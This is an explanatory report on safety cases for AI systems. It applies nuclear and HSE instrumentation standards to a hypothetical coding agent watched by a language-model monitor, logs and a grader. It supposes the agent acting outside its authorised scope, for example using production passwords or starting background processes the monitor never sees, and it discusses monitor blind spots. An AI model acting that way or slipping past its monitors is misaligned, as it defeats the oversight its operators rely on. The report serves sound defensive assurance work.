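# Assurance cases for AI systems: which monitors, logs and evaluators can support safety claims

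## What is a safety case, and how does a reading become evidence in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military equipment, and regulators or senior managers read them before deciding whether the system may run. "Assurance case" is the broader term for the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have adopted the method for AI systems. Much of the evidence available to them comes from instruments attached to the system: monitors that watch it while it runs, logs that record what it did, and evaluators that judge its behaviour.

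*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The railways and offshore oil followed after disasters that included the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing came last, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the people who build and run the system choose how to meet it and argue that they have. But the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed that writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopted the method largely on face validity, without robust evidence that it works.

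*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British nuclear inspectors, calls for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is factual material such as a test report, an inspection record or a count taken from a log. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a set of templates for autonomous vehicles that a top claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly against evidence, so safety case writers break it into subclaims until evidence can support or refute each one.

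Every claim also has a context, which includes the version of the system, where it runs, and the list of hazards considered. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, treat context as a further assertion that needs justification. If an argument addresses hazards one by one and its list is missing one, good evidence about the others does not make up for the omission.

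### Monitors, logs and evaluators

A monitor watches a system while it runs and may raise an alarm or intervene. A log is a stored record of what the system did, which somebody reads afterwards. An evaluator judges behaviour against a criterion, and can be a program or an AI model (an automated evaluator) or an outside organisation. These instruments differ in how people use them, though the underlying technology may be identical. A language model that reads an agent's commands and blocks some of them is a monitor. If the same model runs with the same instructions over stored transcripts, it is an evaluator and the transcripts are a log.

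As a hypothetical example, a company lets a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code with little supervision, work on its software. The company authorises the agent to edit the repositories named in its task, run tests in an isolated environment and propose changes for a human to approve, but not to use production passwords, alter its own permissions or contact outside servers. A language-model monitor reads each command before it runs, and can block it and alert an engineer. A log store keeps the commands, file changes and network requests that reach it. Each week an automated grader, also a language model, reads a sample of finished sessions from the log store and marks each as inside or outside the authorised scope. The company wants to claim in its safety case that "the agent rarely acts outside its authorised scope".

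### Protective and evidential roles

The monitor in this example has two roles. It has a protective role when it blocks commands, which reduces risk. The amount of risk reduction that the company claims from the monitor is called its credit. Credit depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection fails when it is needed. The monitor has an evidential role when the company cites the number of alarms it raised to support a claim about the agent. It can fill this role without blocking anything, as long as the number of alarms reflects what the agent did.

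The log store and the grader only provide evidence here, because the agent has already acted by the time the grader marks a session. They would also have a protective role if the company connected them to a response, such as suspending the agent after a bad week.

An instrument's failures have different consequences depending on whether it serves as a safeguard or as a source of evidence. If a monitor used as a safeguard misses a dangerous command, one harmful action goes through. If a monitor used as a source of evidence misses it, the company comes to believe something false about the agent, and may then widen the agent's permissions or drop a human review. When one monitor does both jobs, a dangerous command it doesn't recognise runs unblocked and is also left out of the count, so the count can be lowest when the monitor is protecting least. Blocking also makes the count harder to interpret,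 because ten blocked commands are evidence about what the agent attempts, while the company's claim is about what the agent does.

### From a reading to a claim

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way of writing assurance cases, in which subclaims should guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. Ordinary practice requires only that they make it likely. The most useful idea here is that evidence enters an argument in two steps. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a measured claim as a statement of what the evidence is, and a useful claim as a statement of what it means. For example, software testers might make the measured claim that their tests reached a certain demanding level of coverage of the program's decisions. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code,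 and getting there takes a theory of testing that a reviewer can inspect and dispute.

Bloomfield and Rushby's longer paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), illustrates the gap with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Inspectors had counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage, 1.55 on the fuel system and 1.11 on the engine. They had examined only planes that survived, so their figures supported the measured claim that a plane can survive heavy damage to the fuselage, not the claim that the fuselage most needed armour. Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

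The same mistake is easy to make with the coding agent. The measured claim that the monitor raised no alarms in 10,000 sessions does not by itself establish the useful claim that the agent rarely acts outside its scope, because the monitor may never have received some of the agent's actions or may have failed to recognise violations. AI safety cases sometimes omit the argument needed to connect the two kinds of claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template on cyber misuse in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no connecting argument.

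How strongly does a reading support the useful claim? Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a measure from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

The weight of a piece of evidence is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that an agent took no out-of-scope actions in a period, the alternative is that it took five, and, for simplicity, the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the claim is true, the monitor is certain to stay silent. If the claim is false, a monitor that catches 90% of such actions, each independently of the others, would miss all five about once in 100,000 times, so its silence has a weight of 5. A monitor with a 20% catch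 rate would miss all five about a third of the time, and the weight falls to about 0.5. The weight also falls if the misses are correlated. If all five actions exploit one blind spot, so that the 90% monitor catches either all of them or none, the chance of silence is one in ten and the weight is 1. An empty alarm list can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the monitor's catch rate and on whether its misses are correlated, and the list doesn't show either of these.

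Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect engineers to calculate this in most cases, but they want them to ask the question. Their own example, which is close to the company's grader, is a test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed. Its developers validated it extensively on the previous version of a system, but a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and they have changed slightly. The old validation does not distinguish a sound oracle from an unsound one for the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby give it zero weight without further evidence. The same applies to a grader that the company checked against last year's agent or last year's list of permissions.

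Even a perfect reading is limited evidence of a system's future behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Showing by testing alone that an airliner meets its limit of roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Regulators still certify airliners because design, analysis and review give them prior confidence, and test results add to it. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on a developer's failure to find problems at deployment. Ten thousand clean sessions would give the company only about an even chance that the next ten thousand will be clean, unless it can also explain why its agent should stay within scope.

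### Defeaters and confidence in the evidence

A defeater is a reason or observation that, if it holds, undermines a claim or the link between the evidence and the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim: an engineer finds that the agent used a production password last month. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when an outage turns out to have wiped two days of records. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The alarm count may be accurate, for example, while the agent can start background processes whose commands never pass through the monitor. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for both of the last two.)

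In Assurance 2.0, anyone may attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument, and the authors must investigate it. If the defeater holds, they have to repair the argument, and possibly the system. If it fails, they can keep it on file for later readers with the same worry. A defeater that holds but is too minor to matter can stay as a residual doubt if the authors say so openly. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim counts as unsupported rather than false. The argument is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Bias could most easily enter when an author dismisses a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale, underlying assumptions and potential impact of each defeater, so that reviewers can audit the reasoning behind a dismissal.

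Many defeaters concern the evidence and not the system, and Hawkins and colleagues argue that the two should be kept separate. Their safety argument contains only material with a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument, and is linked to it at marked points wherever the safety argument uses an inference, context or evidence. They observe that test evidence can mislead because the oracle is faulty, the testers tried the wrong version, or something corrupted the results before analysis. Graders and logs can fail in closely similar ways. Under this scheme, the monitor's ability to block commands belongs in the safety argument, and the reasons to trust its alarm count belong in the confidence argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the separation to systems in use, keeping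 operational arguments separate from the design-time argument but linked to it at marked points.

Bloomfield and colleagues add to each piece of evidence a claim that the evidence is trustworthy, but acknowledge that the evidence for that claim needs trusting too, which creates a regress. In practice, safety case writers stop where Hawkins and colleagues suggest, when no reasonable observer would deny that the material counts in the claim's favour.

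Expressing confidence as a single number has proved harder. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods and found that every one could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby's early methods multiply the confidence in each subclaim or add up the doubts, so deleting a branch of the argument raises the calculated confidence. In August 2025 they stopped recommending those methods for general use, in favour of newer ones that take the structure of the argument into account. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyber misuse, suggests that comparisons between arguments are more promising than any absolute figure. It also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so the approach is better understood as a demanding standard than as common practice.

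### What the coding-agent claim requires

The company must replace "rarely" with a number before any reading can support its claim. Suppose it claims that the current version of the agent, working in the current repositories, acts outside its scope in fewer than one session in a thousand. The company can then state what each instrument measures and what else must be true for its readings to support the claim.

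| Instrument | Measured claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The number of alarms per thousand sessions | Every route by which the agent can act passes through the monitor. The monitor flags most out-of-scope commands, including unusual ones. It ran throughout the period in one known version. Engineers have separated true alarms from false ones. |
| Log store | The commands, file changes and network requests on record | Every session leaves a complete record. The agent cannot edit or delete records. A reader can tell an outage from a quiet period. Each record identifies the version of the agent. |
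| Grader | The share of sampled sessions marked out of scope | The grader's criterion matches the company's written scope. The company knows how often the grader errs in each direction on sessions like these. The sample is representative. |

The conditions are linked. The grader reads only what the log store holds, so a gap in the records makes the grader's figure unreliable even if the grader is faultless. Agreement between instruments may also be weaker evidence than it looks. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is true. If the company built its monitor and its grader on the same underlying model, the two probably share blind spots, so a clean report from the grader is unsurprising after a week without alerts from the monitor and adds little.

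Everything in the table can go out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier may update without notice. Such an update could change the agent, the monitor or the grader after the company has checked it, and the measured claims would then describe a system no longer in use.

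### Classified, low-integrity and unclassified instruments

Older safety-critical industries grade equipment by how much depends on it, rather than leaving such conditions to each company's judgement. The grade determines how much proof is required. A classified instrument has a safety class or integrity level, and its makers built and checked it to the standard for that level. In aviation software, developers must write both high-level and low-level requirements at the top three of the four levels that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, but only high-level requirements at the lowest. A low-integrity instrument has also been assessed, but its owners rely on it for less than they would an instrument at the lowest formal level. An unclassified instrument has no safety class, often because nobody has assessed it. The company's monitor, log store and grader are all unclassified.

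In the safety sense, a monitor is unclassified if nobody has assessed it against a formal standard and given it a class. This differs from the government sense, in which anyone may read an unclassified document, so a monitor whose design is a trade secret can still be unclassified. The company's monitor may be very good at its job, but no such assessment has established how good.

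## How do safety standards decide which instruments are classified?

In the British nuclear industry, an instrument's safety class depends on the job it does in a particular plant and the harm that would follow if that job were not done. The instrument's quality matters afterwards, when the operator has to show that it is good enough for its class. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge operators' schemes against a worked example in ONR's *Categorisation of Safety Functions and Classification of Structures, Systems and Components* (2019). Operators may use other methods, but ONR expects them to categorise each safety function, then classify the equipment, and then use the class to determine which standards apply.

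### Categorising the function

A safety function is a purpose that the plant must achieve for safety, and ONR wants operators to describe it with as little mention of equipment as possible. At the highest level, a reactor must control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the core and confine radioactive material. Analysts break these functions into narrower ones until it is clear which system delivers each. For an electric furnace that heats radioactive material, one such function is to detect overheating and disconnect the power. A function belongs in Category A if it plays a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B if it makes a significant contribution, and Category C if it contributes in any other way.

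Analysts assign each function an initial category based on the radiation dose that people could receive if nothing performed it and how often the plant will need it. They plot these two estimates on separate charts for people on and off the site, and use the higher of the two resulting categories. If a function lies close to a boundary between categories and the estimates are uncertain, they assume the more demanding category.

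They then use judgement to adjust the result. In one of ONR's examples, the housing of an air filter fails and a laboratory worker inhales a dose of 3 millisieverts. The function's initial category is B. But the worker is trained and wears a dust mask, and the laboratory has air monitors and evacuation arrangements, so there is a good case for Category C. If the same filter sits outside the building and its failure would give 2 millisieverts to each of 100 people in a nearby canteen, the function stays in Category B even though each person's dose is smaller.

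ONR expects operators to do all this before they classify any equipment, and not to let a design they already have in mind influence the result. The category of "relieve excess pressure", for example, should not depend on how many relief valves the plant has or how good they are, because the harm from excess pressure is the same either way. If designers started from the valves, they could argue that pressure relief is unimportant because the plant is well equipped, and then buy cheaper valves because pressure relief is unimportant. They would also tend to overlook functions that had no equipment yet.

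The same reasoning applies by analogy to the coding agent. The company would first ask how much harm could result if nothing stopped the agent from using production passwords, and only then ask whether its language-model monitor is a suitable way to stop it. If the company starts with the monitor, it will probably list only the dangers that the monitor catches.

### From category to class

An item's class depends mainly on the category of its function and on how prominent the item is in delivering that function.

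| Category of function | Principal means | Significant means | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| B | Class 2 | Class 3 | |
| C | Class 3 | | |

Several rules stop operators from assigning a system too low a class. If two systems deliver the same function, the operator must name one as the principal means, and cannot avoid the higher class by calling both merely significant. Two Class 2 systems are not normally an acceptable substitute for one Class 1 system. The class applies to the whole chain from sensor to actuator, and to the power or cooling it depends on, except for any part that the operator can show does not affect the function. An item with several functions takes its class from the function in the highest category.

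An instrument's class can still change for practical reasons. ONR describes a small experimental reactor in which a computer continuously adjusts the control rods. This constant use would initially put the computer in Class 1, but software that complex may not be able to reach the reliability that Class 1 requires. If the operator can show this, and that the plant needs the computer, the computer may drop to Class 3. To compensate, a separate protection system, which cuts power to the magnets holding the rods and lets them fall, must rise from Class 2 to Class 1.

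The class then determines the standards for design, manufacture, installation, commissioning, maintenance, testing and inspection. Class 1 and 2 items should follow codes written for the nuclear industry, while ordinary industrial codes may be enough for Class 3. If no established code fits, operators should adapt one from similar equipment. If they can't, they must use experience, tests and analysis to show that the item will perform as its class requires. ONR warns inspectors not to presume that a correct classification makes the safety measures sufficient or the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

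### What a computer-based instrument must show

Software makes the demonstration harder, because a complex program can contain faults that no practical amount of testing will reveal. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) divides the case for a computer-based system into two parts, production excellence and independent confidence-building. The system's class determines how rigorous each part must be.

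Production excellence means that the makers worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. It has these elements:

- The developers followed current standards for safety software.
- They worked under a modern quality management system.
- A test programme covered every function of the system. Before installation, people who had no part in the specification or design verified each phase of the work and validated the integrated system against its specification. After installation, people who had no part in the specification, design or manufacture devised a demonstration that the system works with the plant. The programme also includes dynamic testing, in which testers run the complete system to see whether it behaves as intended.

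Independent confidence-building starts when the manufacturer has finished. A team independent of the supplier searches the final software for faults, partly through static analysis, which examines code without running it. It also checks the design and production processes and whether the test programme was adequate. ONR wants the team to use different methods from the supplier's wherever practicable. For Class 1 systems, and potentially for Class 2, another independent group judges whether the chosen checks are rigorous enough.

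Statistical testing can contribute to either part. Testers pick demands at random, in the proportions that the system will meet in operation, and run each test from an identical starting state. If the probability of failure on demand is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 1% after about 46,000 tests, so a tester who has seen no failures by then can be 99% confident that the true probability is no higher than that. About 7,000 tests without a failure give only 50% confidence. ONR notes that building the test oracle can also be difficult.

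If the assessment finds a weakness in the production process, the operator must add compensating activities aimed at that weakness. For example, if the developers never carried out static analysis, the operator could arrange for it afterwards. The independent team could not then count that analysis as its own check, and would need something suitably different, such as analysis with another tool.

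If the independent team finds many faults, correcting them is not enough, because the production process that let them through may have let through others. The operator has to re-examine the process for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. Strong results for either the production process or the independent checks can reduce what ONR asks of the other, but both have to be sound.

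### Smart devices that the buyer cannot open

Many plants buy instruments that contain a processor. ONR calls a sensor, actuator or similar component a "smart device" if its functions are limited and the buyer can adjust some settings but cannot add or change functions. These devices need the same two-part case as any other computer-based system. The case is difficult to make because the manufacturer holds much of the evidence and treats it as a trade secret, and usually designed the device for general industry and not to nuclear standards.

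British operators normally deal with this by assessing the manufacturer's development process against IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. Small gaps may not matter. For example, if the manufacturer has no formal staff development programme, reviewing its engineers' CVs and qualifications may be enough. Larger gaps need compensating activities, some of which only the manufacturer can do.

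Higher classes call for more independent checks. In an example scheme from ONR, suitable checks for a device in Class 3, the lowest class, include tests of the device type, commissioning tests, maintenance records, data on earlier use, evidence of the manufacturer's track record and an analysis of how the hardware could fail. Class 2 adds analysis and review of the source code and certification by an independent body. Class 1 adds statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment and a review of the software tools used.

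Some manufacturers will not release their source code. For every class, ONR expects the operator to show that it made reasonable efforts to obtain the code. Without it, a Class 3 device may still be acceptable with a broader set of other checks, such as additional dynamic testing. At Class 2, statistical testing may be an appropriate alternative. Good practice for Class 1 requires rigorous analysis of the code, so a refusal would be much harder to compensate for.

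An operator can also assess a device once for use in many places, as long as it records the assessment's limits and shows that the device suits each new application. Even so, *COTS computer-based devices* (Rousse, 2025) describes qualifying bought-in devices as an ongoing challenge for British nuclear licensees, with research questions still open.

A language model that a company rents from a supplier is closed in much the same way. The comparison has limits, though, because ONR's approach takes advantage of the relative simplicity of smart devices.

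### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts on demand, such as an emergency shut-off, each level covers a tenfold range in the probability of failure on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Corresponding ONR class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | Class 3 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | Class 2 |
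| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Class 1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Class 1 |

The last column is ONR's interpretation, because no standard maps the levels directly onto nuclear classes. ONR also limits how low a probability of failure an operator may claim for any single computer-based system.

The main difference between the schemes is that a SIL expresses how much risk reduction a function has to provide, while ONR first assigns a class based on the importance of the function and the prominence of the equipment. The expected probability of failure then follows from the class. The schemes overlap in practice because ONR uses the techniques that IEC 61508 lists for each SIL to decide how a computer-based system of a given class should have been developed.

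A safety level requires a development process as well as a numerical target because hardware and software fail in different ways. Simple hardware mostly fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate, and adding a second component usually helps. Suppose two liquid-level sensors each fail on one demand in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one demand in 10,000. If the failures instead come from a software fault that misreads the level whenever foam covers the liquid, both sensors fail on one demand in a hundred, because they run the same program and are exposed to the same foam. The second sensor then adds no protection against the fault.

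Component quality does not determine the rate of systematic failures, which come from faults built into a design. IEC 61508 therefore requires manufacturers to show how developers avoided and removed these faults, as well as showing a low hardware failure rate, and its expectations rise at higher safety integrity levels. ONR's expectations for static analysis are an example of this grading. A design review may be enough for Class 3. For Class 2, analysts may also trace control and data flow through the program. For Class 1, they would also be expected to test values at the edges of the permitted ranges, inspect the code formally and look for errors that occur only when it runs.

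The weak point is the link between the development process and the failure probability. ONR tells inspectors to evaluate the contribution of software faults qualitatively, based on the complexity of the design, the quality of development, the test results and operating experience. Under IEC 61513, a nuclear standard, software reliability is also usually a qualitative measure. For a device rated SIL 2, engineers may have calculated the hardware part of the failure probability, but the software part usually rests on judgement about how well people built and checked the software.

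### The 2026 revision

ONR is revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which both guides are based on. It consulted on the revision from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) would leave the procedure largely unchanged. It keeps Categories A to C and Classes 1 to 3, and operators would still categorise functions first. The classes would apply to "safety measures", which include human actions as well as equipment. ONR already expects operators to classify human actions by an equivalent method, so this change is smaller than it looks.

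The changes for software are mainly in terminology. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) replaces "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" because some systems depend on programmable logic chips rather than conventional software. The 2023 guide already treats the two alike. The draft principle on these systems still calls for good production and independent assessment, but no longer uses the terms "production excellence" and "confidence-building".

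A proposed change to dose levels could affect the categories. ONR proposes to raise the level below which its inspectors should not seek further improvements. For faults that a plant must be designed to handle, the level would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts on site and from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts off site. The 2019 guide marks the old figures on its category charts for reference, so ONR may redraw the charts.

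Issue 7 of the guide on computer-based systems, dated December 2023, appears to be the latest and made no technical changes to Issue 6. The guide's next major review is due in December 2026. It still cites the 2018 edition of *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*, so the review will have at least one new document to consider, the 2026 edition. That edition, from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, is a common position of eleven regulators and technical support organisations.

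### One sensor, two jobs

Suppose a plant pumps radioactive liquid into a tank and buys two identical smart level sensors. One feeds an automatic shut-off that closes the inlet valve when the level is too high. The other feeds a trend display, which shows operators how the level has changed over the past week.

The shut-off's function is to stop the filling before the tank overflows. If analysts put that function in Category B, the shut-off and its sensor belong in Class 2, because the shut-off is the principal means of performing it. The operator then has to show that the manufacturer's development process meets SIL 2, try to obtain the source code, commission independent checks, and maintain and test the sensor to the same standard as the rest of the shut-off.

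The display shows operators how the level is changing. If the safety case relies on them to notice a slow rise and act before the shut-off is needed, the display contributes to safety. Analysts might put its function in Category C, and the second sensor would then be in Class 3, which calls for a SIL 1 development process and ordinary industrial standards. If operators use the display only to schedule deliveries, it has no safety function and the sensor needs no class. The two sensors may be equally reliable, but the operating company has much better grounds for relying on the one it assessed to Class 2.

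ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) similarly distinguishes two alarms. A "High" alarm means that a reading has left its preferred level but is still within the normal range, and operators can correct it themselves. A "High High" alarm means that a fault has taken the plant outside that range, so a safety system acts automatically and alerts the operators. The "High" alarm belongs to a safety-related system, which helps run the plant but also has a safety benefit. These names describe what a system does and do not determine its class. If the tank had no automatic shut-off, and an operator had to close the valve after seeing the level on the display, the display would support the principal means of preventing an overflow, and its sensor could be in Class 2 after all.

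Different parts of one installation can also have different classes. ONR gives the example of a tank of water that shields people from radioactive sources, with sensors that measure the water's quality as it passes through a treatment loop. The sensors may need only Class 3, because poor water quality would lead at worst to a small dose. But the seals where the sensors enter the pipework are in Class 1, because a leak there could drain the tank and expose an operator to a fatal dose.

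To save money, the plant might use a single level sensor for both the shut-off and the display. That sensor would be in Class 2, the higher of the two classes. The operator would also have to make sure that a fault in the display could not interfere with the shut-off. The plant would lose a warning too, since a sensor stuck at a low reading would disable the shut-off while the display showed a normal level. The coding agent's monitor also has two jobs. If the nuclear rule applied to it by analogy, the company would have to assess it to the standard for the more important job.

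## How much can a safety case claim from an unclassified monitor?

Many instruments in chemical plants and on oil platforms help to prevent accidents without having a safety integrity level. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers two groups of them. Owners of a low-integrity function have assessed the risk and know that the function reduces it by a factor of ten or less. If that assessment is missing or unfinished, the function's integrity is undefined.

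The factor of ten is the point where SIL 1 begins, not an estimate of what an ordinary instrument achieves. BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instruments, sets no requirements below SIL 1, apart from its rules for working out which level a function needs. HSE gives no figure for functions of undefined integrity, which would include the coding agent's monitor.

An inspector treats an unassessed instrument as a safety function if its action could help prevent an event that might seriously injure people or damage the environment. The owner must then manage it under the same eight provisions that apply to low-integrity safety functions. HSE wrote these provisions for industrial equipment. The right-hand column below shows what they could mean, by analogy, for the company's language-model monitor.

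| HSE's provision | A possible equivalent for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Competent people are responsible for the instrument | Named engineers understand the model and its instructions |
| The safety function has a clear and precise specification | A written list states which commands the monitor must block |
| Control and safety functions are independent wherever reasonably practicable | The agent cannot stop the monitor or change its settings |
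| Accurate documents show the components and how they are configured | A record gives the model version, instructions, thresholds and connections |
| Periodic inspection looks for deterioration and unexpected changes | Engineers compare the running configuration with the record |
| Periodic maintenance follows the maker's recommendations | Engineers act on the supplier's notices about updates and withdrawals |
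| Periodic testing looks for dangerous hidden faults | Engineers submit forbidden commands in an isolated environment |
| Management of change covers access to software, and backups | Nobody changes the model or its instructions without approval, and the old version stays available |

A careful software team would do most of this anyway. This work would show that the monitor is connected and working, but not how often it misses forbidden commands. A monitor that misses one forbidden command in five would still pass a test of ten such commands about 11% of the time.

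### Alarms and the people who answer them

An alarm reduces risk only if somebody responds to it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives four example classes of alarm, two of which are general alarms, one for equipment reliability and one for product quality. The other two protect against major accidents, and the boundary between them is again a risk reduction factor of 10. A low-integrity safety alarm has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 or more. A safety alarm with a lower probability of failure counts as a safety instrumented system, so BS EN 61511 applies to it. Both kinds of safety alarm are "highly managed", which means they need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than general alarms.

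The alarm function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and whatever valve or switch the operator uses. The operator's response alone can account for all of the allowed failure probability. In its guidance on control systems, HSE puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care with training, instructions and alarm design might bring it down to one in a hundred.

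Suppose the company's monitor only alerts an engineer. If it catches 90% of dangerous commands and the engineer stops 90% of those in time, together they stop 81%. The other 19% get through, so the risk reduction factor is about 5. A perfect monitor would raise the factor only to 10, unless the company also improved the engineer's response.

An instrument's failure can increase risk even if the safety case claims no risk reduction from the instrument. HSE does not normally regard alarm systems as safety related, though they help operators act before a safety system has to. But HSE expects designers to account for the failure of an ordinary control system if it would place more demands on a safety system. By the same reasoning, a monitor that crashes and lets every command through unread would place more demands on the next safeguard, and the company's risk estimate should include this.

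### ONR's limits for software

ONR, the nuclear regulator, is stricter than HSE about instruments that contain software. Without a sufficiently robust justification, it expects operators to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands (3 × 10⁻¹). It chose this figure so that any claim of around one failure in ten demands would clearly need justifying, normally with the two-part case based on good production and independent checks. For a Class 3 system with a claim of only one in ten, published results from an accredited test house may be enough for the production part, if the operator has checked that they fit its own use.

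| What the operator claims credit for | Best probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-based system without a robust justification | about 0.3 | about 3 |
| Several low-integrity systems together in one fault sequence | about 0.1 | about 10 |
| One Class 3 system with strong evidence | 0.01 | 100 |
| One Class 2 system with strong evidence | 0.001 | 1,000 |
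| Any single computer-based system | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

A fault sequence is the chain of events that leads from an initial fault to harm. ONR limits the combined claim for a sequence because the instruments along it may fail from the same cause, as when the same foam made the two level sensors give false readings. Assessors find it hard to estimate how likely a shared software failure is.

ONR is also concerned that several small claims can combine into a large one and distort the rest of the safety case. Suppose a plant has three minor alarms that warn of a rising tank level, and its analysts credit each with reducing the need for the automatic shut-off by a factor of ten. The shut-off would then appear to be needed a thousand times less often. How often a function is needed helps to set its category, so the analysts might give the shut-off a lower class, and the plant could have a weaker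 shut-off because of alarms that nobody had checked thoroughly. If an operator wants to claim more than the combined limit, ONR tells inspectors to consider whether each instrument should meet the full requirements for a safety system.

Even in highly engineered systems, multiplying the failure rates of two protection systems is valid only if they fail independently. The Sizewell B reactor needed protection that would fail no more than once in ten million demands. Its designers combined a primary system that would fail once in 1,000 demands with a secondary system that would fail once in 10,000. They could justify multiplying the two figures because the secondary system was simple hardware. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, says that showing two complex computer-based systems to be independent "remains an open question despite significant research". Where a plant needs better than one failure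 in 10,000 demands, ONR normally expects a simple hardware backup, although it will consider two different computer-based systems case by case.

Nuclear regulators do not exempt AI from rules of this kind. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says in its 2026 edition that its positions still apply to AI and machine learning in nuclear power plants. It also accepts that a required level of software reliability is "less demonstrable than other requirements". A coding agent at a software company is outside the scope of both documents, so ONR's numbers apply to its monitor only by analogy. They may even be too generous, because a language model that reads commands may be easier to fool than a tank level gauge.

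### Three monitors that each miss one action in ten

Suppose the company adds two more monitors, and testing suggests that each of the three misses one dangerous action in ten. An action gets through only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. An agent that attempts ten dangerous actions a year would then succeed about once a century. Under ONR's combined limit, the company could claim no better than a miss rate of about one in ten for the three monitors together, so it would have to plan for about one successful action a year.

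The hundredfold difference depends entirely on how many misses the monitors share. In the simplest model, some dangerous actions are invisible to all three monitors, and the monitors fail independently on the rest.

| Share of each monitor's misses that all three have in common | Chance that an action gets past all three | Successful actions a year, from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.01 |
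| One in ten | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Half | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.1 | 1 |

If only one miss in ten is common to all three monitors, about eleven times as many actions get through as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The overlap could come from a shared underlying model, similar training data, or a way for the agent to act that none of the monitors covers. The combined limit equals the result in the bottom row, where the second and third monitors add nothing.

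The company would need to justify the one-in-ten figure for each monitor. If it could not, ONR's starting figure of 0.3 would apply, and a single monitor would let through three actions a year.

### Using readings without claiming credit

A monitor's readings can be useful in a safety case even if the case doesn't credit the monitor with reducing risk. They can corroborate a claim that rests mainly on other evidence. For example, the company might argue that the agent rarely misuses production passwords because it has no access to them, and a lack of password alarms would be consistent with that. An unusual reading can also prompt an investigation or show that an assumption no longer holds, such as when a session record lists a version of the agent that the company never tested.

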